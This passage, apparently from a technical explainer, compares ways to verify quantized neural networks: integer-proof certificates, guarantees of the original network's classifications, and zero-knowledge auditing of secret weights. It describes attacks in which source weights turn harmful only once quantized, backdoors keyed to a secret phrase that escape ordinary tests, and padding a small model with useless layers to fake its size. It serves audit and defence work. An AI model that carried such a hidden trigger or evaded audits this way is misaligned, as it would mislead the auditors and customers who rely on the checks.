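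PANDA carries out this analysis on integers, mostly with 14 bits, so its proofs apply only to the integer version of the network. Suppose the limit is −0.002 but rounding could have shifted it by 0.003. The limit for the original floating-point network might then be +0.001, which would leave room for a wrong answer. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every result that the floating-point analysis certified, and the limits usually differed by less than 1%. This agreement is evidence about the tested networks and doesn't prove anything about others. Azkaban, a related system, tracks a range that contains the rounding error at every step, so its certificates stay valid despite the rounding.

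A PANDA certificate also wouldn't apply to a 4-bit version of the same classifier. The developer would have to analyse that version separately, or prove how much it can differ from the original.

A correct conversion can still change which class a network picks. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents a method called CoMPAQt for guaranteeing the original network's classifications. In one of its examples, a class's score is the input times 0.9, minus 0.63. For an input of 0.7, the score is exactly 0, and another class wins with 0.01. In a 4-bit version with steps of 1/15, the input becomes 11/15 and the weight becomes 14/15. Their product is about 0.684, and subtracting 0.63 leaves 0.054. This rounds to 1/15, so the first class wins.

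CoMPAQt calculates the highest confidence at which the quantized network can disagree with the original on any input. If that limit is 0.3, a user can accept any answer with confidence above 0.3 and rerun the other inputs at higher precision. The combined system always gives the original network's answer, and it reduced the computation by a factor of 3.8 on average.

A proof of conversion does not provide this kind of guarantee, which so far exists only for small classifiers. Even one 8-bit neuron has an output with about 256 steps, and the analysis has to consider all the neurons together. Language models are much larger, and they disagree with their quantized versions too often for a strict guarantee to be realistic.

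### Testing the committed weights

The most direct way to find out how a served model behaves is to test the served weights. If the file is public, anyone can run the tests. For secret weights, the zkLLMPoT system by Liang and colleagues lets an auditor do so without seeing them:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how readily it refuses harmful requests, and sets a range of acceptable scores.
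2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor then chooses the test inputs, so the developer can't adapt the weights to them.
4. The developer runs the model and proves the score in zero knowledge.

For 512 tokens of text, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate timings that Liang and colleagues measured for the main operations on made-up data, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. At 131 seconds per question, the 2,164 questions needed for a two-point margin on MMLU would take more than three days on one GPU, which is practical for an occasional audit.

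The developer has to commit to the converted weights, not the original checkpoint. The committed weights can be exact for Q8_0 and Q4_K tensors. Every F16 scale is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, so every weight that the file's formula restores is also a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, and the developer can store it as an integer without rounding. But the proof still computes activations in integers, so the score on an ordinary server may differ slightly from the proved score.

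Checkpoints that turn harmful when quantized should be easier than ordinary backdoors to catch by testing the served model. In the attacks that ReQOR addresses, quantization is the only trigger, so the converted model behaves harmfully without a secret phrase. An auditor who asks it to write some code could notice the problem quickly. If an attacker also required a secret phrase, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the harmful behaviour.

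| Problem | Exact proof of conversion | Test of the served weights |
|---|---|---|
| The converter changed a few codes | Detects it | Detects it only if the test involves the affected behaviour |
| The source weights turn harmful when quantized | Misses it | Detects it if the auditor tests for that behaviour |
| The source weights respond to a secret phrase | Misses it | Misses it unless the auditor guesses the phrase |
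| An honest conversion ruined the model | Misses it | Detects it |
| The weights come from another model of similar quality | Detects it | Usually misses it |

The two kinds of evidence complement each other, and both can refer to the same commitment to the served file. For example, a regulator could ask for a proof that the file came from an approved checkpoint, then test the file for changes in refusals. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a proved score as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

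### What a commitment to secret weights leaves out

A commitment to secret weights doesn't show how much useful computation the model does. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a provider who advertises a large private model but serves a much smaller one. The provider pads the small model to the size of the large one with weights that contribute nothing, then commits to the padded model. For example, a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer whose output weights are all zero has no effect, and the server can skip it.

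A large model with useless layers gives the same answers as the small model without them, so a provider can serve the small one and still prove every answer with the large one. The proofs are valid because they show only that the answer follows from the committed weights. A proof of conversion would not reveal the substitution either, since a correct conversion keeps the useless layers.

The attack fails if a verifier can check that the commitment matches public weights or a checkpoint that a trusted auditor has examined. A proof of training from publicly generated random weights would probably prevent it too, because ordinary training is very unlikely to leave most of a model's layers without any effect.

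Testing the served weights would reveal the quality of the small model, which may be all a customer needs to know. But a customer who pays by the number of parameters could still be overcharged, because the test would not show the model's size.
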